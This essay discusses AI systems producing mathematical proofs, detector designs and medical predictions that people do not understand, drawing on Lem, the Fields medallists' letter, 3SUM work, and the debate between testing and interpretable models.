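In the chapter of *Summa* on the information farm, Lem compares the technologist to a gardener who plants a tree and picks the apples without caring how the tree made them. The scientist wants the algorithm and considers the gardener's attitude "a sin against the Laws of Full Knowledge". Lem thinks these attitudes will change. He evidently expects scientists to become more like gardeners, since he also writes that science will one day deliver predictions without explanations.

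A gardener can ignore botany because he can taste the apples, but he may need it if the tree stops bearing fruit. Scientists can't always check a result so easily. Checking should be easiest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Proofs that hardly anyone understands

Many mathematicians wouldn't be satisfied with results they don't understand. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

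Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people could hardly do it without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them. They also point out that teachers often set problems mainly to develop their students' skills, which a machine's answer doesn't do.

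The British mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of how much people can learn from failing. When he was about 11, he tried to prove that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. He wrote down the differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He noticed that repeated differences eventually become constant for every power. This didn't give him his proof, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later at school.

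In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a range of attitudes among mathematicians. Some want understanding and value problems as a way to get it, while others want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers puts himself in the second group, and he didn't want to tell its members that they had the wrong temperament.

The medallists' view is older than the dispute with AI companies. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise calls understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

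Less than four weeks after the medallists' declaration, OpenAI released hundreds of proofs by an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts 372 results, while MathHelm (2026), a new forum for discussing AI-generated papers, counts 722 manuscripts. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is as hard as solving a large class of problems that nobody expects to solve quickly.

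That proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI model, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She also thought people had a lot to learn from it.

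Other proofs are too long to read. In November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) described how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions closely connected with the prime numbers. The models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about twenty months to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

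The website Hexagon labels papers by how well people understand them. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which overturns a standard assumption about how long some logic puzzles take to solve, is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

A Lean certificate settles whether a theorem is true, provided that somebody has stated the theorem correctly. This takes some care, because a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning in Lean. For the counting numbers, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. But checking a statement usually takes a person far less work than checking a proof. The certificate doesn't give a reason that anyone could use to prove the next theorem.

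A result without understanding also breaks an old rule of mathematics. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises on such releases, states that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. A person who prompts a model may be unable to do any of this.

### What people added to a machine's proof

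People can come to understand a proof that a machine has found. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower the exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note its author wrote two years earlier about why he believed this. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed, which he admitted wasn't mathematical evidence, and that it was his opinion.

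Anthropic's model Claude found a faster method. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. This gain is too small to be useful in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than *n*², and the method's overheads would outweigh that saving. The method would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists cared about the result because it overturned an assumption they had used to explain why many other problems seemed hard.

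The idea behind the method is fairly simple, and a matchmaker can illustrate it. She has *N* men, *N* women and a much shorter list of *D* hobbies, and wants to know how many hobbies certain couples have in common. Going through the list takes *D* steps for each couple. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a way to get the answers for all *N*² couples at once, in little more than *N*² steps. Claude's method follows his but leaves out calculations that contribute only to couples she didn't ask about. If she asked about *N*²/√*D* couples, this brings the total below *N*² steps.

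Computer scientists had already proved that a fast enough method for the matchmaker's problem would give a faster method for 3SUM. They offered this as evidence that the matchmaker's problem was hard, because they thought 3SUM was hard. Once Claude found a faster method for the matchmaker's problem, the same proofs gave faster methods for many other problems, such as finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. So people's understanding of how the problems were connected made one small improvement much more valuable.

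The two authors also improved the proof. According to Vassilevska Williams, Claude had reinvented parts that it could have cited, left out many references, used unnecessary algebra and written a proof that only experts could read. The authors removed the random choices that Claude's method relied on, extended the method to a potentially harder problem and explained how it worked.

Vassilevska Williams also found that people had been close to the result. She and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach with other formulas, and Akmal had described the attempts in notes left untouched since 2023. She gave those notes and some published papers to two public Claude models. With two prompts, each model reached the key method in roughly an hour. Without the notes, both models failed at the first step in all three of their attempts. The experiment was small, and she wrote the prompts after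 she had seen which approach worked. But it suggests that a failed human attempt can be very useful to a machine if somebody writes down the idea behind it.

Some mathematicians are willing to do without understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. But each part had a human author who understood it. Lem similarly remarked that no one person understands every device in use, but society as a whole does. A proof that runs to 17.4 million lines, however, may have parts that nobody understands.

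M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames the profession too. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently. This also affects whether anybody will explain the new proofs, because simplifying someone else's proof is slow work, and a profession that mostly rewards the first proof gives people little reason to do it.

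Lem was closer to right about how machines would prove theorems. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people do it. Language models then proved such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the work. Gowers still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems.

### Gravitational-wave detectors from a search

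Physicists have no certificate to show that an unbuilt design will work. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to look for better ways to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as the collision of black holes. Existing detectors send laser light down two long arms and back. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, which alters the pattern the light makes when the two beams meet again.

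The researchers gave the program a large grid of components, such as lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable settings. The program simulated how much noise the arrangement would produce, followed the gradient to better settings, and repeated this from many starting points. Its best designs could observe up to fifty times the volume of the universe that the best human design could under similar constraints. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so this means seeing up to about 3.7 times as far.

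Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the early designs looked like a mess, with no symmetry or beauty. The researchers simplified one of them and spent months working out why it was so good. The design sent the light around an extra ring, kilometres long, before it reached the sensor. This seemed to reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. The researchers published fifty designs in a public collection but have explained only some of them.

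The physicists had good reasons to work out how the design works. Such a detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and its builders would want to know which mirrors need the greatest precision and which they could leave out. A simulation also contains only the physics that people put into it. Thompson's circuits and Layzell's radios depended on things that a simulation would have omitted, and a search can just as easily exploit a simulation's errors. Once physicists know what the ring does, they can calculate its effect independently and consider adding one to a different detector.

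In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede explains when this kind of ignorance matters. He relies on an old distinction between how people come up with an idea and what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments, and they didn't need to understand how dreams produce ideas. Duede argues that scientists can treat an opaque network the same way if they use it only to suggest ideas that they then justify by other means.

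One of his examples comes from the study of knots. Mathematicians had two sets of measurements of a knot, one geometric and one algebraic, and didn't know how they were related. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic measurement from the geometric ones, and found that its predictions depended mostly on three of them. The mathematicians used this to guess a formula, found knots that didn't fit it, corrected the formula and proved it. Others can check their proof without looking inside the network.

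Duede's argument also applies to the 3SUM method, because the proof doesn't depend on Claude. It applies less well to the detectors until somebody builds one or independently checks the calculation. It doesn't apply when a network's output is the only evidence, as when a network predicts that a patient will probably survive and the doctor has no other way to tell.

### How much testing can establish

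The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that doctors may use such a network if careful tests have shown that it is accurate for the purpose. Doctors have often used drugs without being sure why they worked. Aspirin is one example, and lithium, long used to treat bipolar disorder, is another.

London also warns that plausible explanations in medicine are often wrong. One example is a trial of heart drugs from the 1980s. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have certain irregular heartbeats, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but in 1989 researchers reported that 56 of 730 patients who took either of two such drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 who took a placebo. Patients would have been better off if doctors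 had insisted on a test before relying on the explanation.

How much a test can establish depends on its size. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*pn*) if *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in at most about 3/*n* of cases. If it passes 300 trials, this limit is 1 per cent. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need three million trials without a failure.

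This rule assumes that nobody picked the system for having passed those trials, but a breeder picks systems for that reason. Suppose he has 10,000 variants that each fail 2 per cent of the time, and he keeps only those that pass 300 trials without failing. About 23 will pass by luck. The rule would put their failure rate at 1 per cent or less, but it is still 2 per cent. He needs to test the survivors again on new cases.

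The trials also have to resemble the cases in which people will use the system. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and often put them straight into intensive care, where they survived more often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthma patients home, some would have died.

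Testing on more records of the same kind would not have helped, because in every batch the patients with asthma would have done well. The researchers noticed the problem because this program wrote its rules in words. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned similar ones that nobody had spotted.

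### Choosing a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not have to take this risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

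Her best-known example involves COMPAS, a secret commercial program that judges in parts of the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Using records from Florida, Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, for instance because it treats young men and young women differently.

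Rudin also objects to a popular compromise, in which people keep the black box and use a second, simpler program to explain its decisions. If the simpler program matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and people can't tell which.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with her about such explanations but, like London, recommend thorough testing instead. They discuss coloured maps that mark the parts of an X-ray a network relied on. A map may highlight a patch of lung, but the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant in the same place.

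Wood and Rebera put more weight on the people who use the system. They imagine an opaque program that flags someone in a security video as a threat. The operator sees that the person is unarmed and prevents a tragedy. They write mainly about soldiers but think much of their argument applies to medicine. Their argument works when the user can check the answer in some other way, as the operator does by looking for a gun. A doctor can't tell by looking at a patient whether they will be alive in a month.

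Ratti distinguishes between tracing how a system reached its result and establishing that it responds to what scientists in the field consider relevant, which he calls tracking. The asthma rule shows that a readable model only helps if somebody who knows the subject reads it. The researchers could trace the rule easily, but they rejected it because they knew enough medicine to see that it tracked how hospitals treated people rather than how ill they were.

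London and Rudin disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. He wants evidence that a system works for its purpose, and she wants people to stop using black boxes when a readable model would do as well. For tables of measurements, Rudin seems to have the better case, because a readable model loses little accuracy. For scans and photographs, black boxes are harder to replace, and London's approach may be the only practical one. The evidence should then come from a trial of what happens to patients when doctors follow the system, because good results on old records aren't enough. A trial like that would have exposed the asthma rule, but it would have harmed some patients, which reading the rule avoided.

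### More results than people can test

Lem wanted to do without the scientist's kind of understanding because he expected science to run out of scientists. AI has already made it much cheaper to write papers. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, gives figures from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. It received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026, which is a doubling roughly every five years. Lem thought that the number of journals doubling every fifteen years was alarming. (The comparison is rough, because some of the growth must come from researchers who used to publish elsewhere.)

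In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the cap sharpened a debate about protecting the scientific literature from low-quality work produced with AI. A cap reduces the number of papers on one server but doesn't help anyone decide which papers to read.

Laboratories may face a similar problem. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones will pile up. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month may still do better with a hundred to choose from than with twelve, but only if its scientists can tell which are promising. An explanation can help them, because it may let them rule out a whole group of ideas without testing each one. If a model supplies a hundred ideas without explanations, the scientists can go by its past record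 on similar problems, if it has one, or work out for themselves which ideas make sense, though that takes up the time Lem hoped a farm would save.
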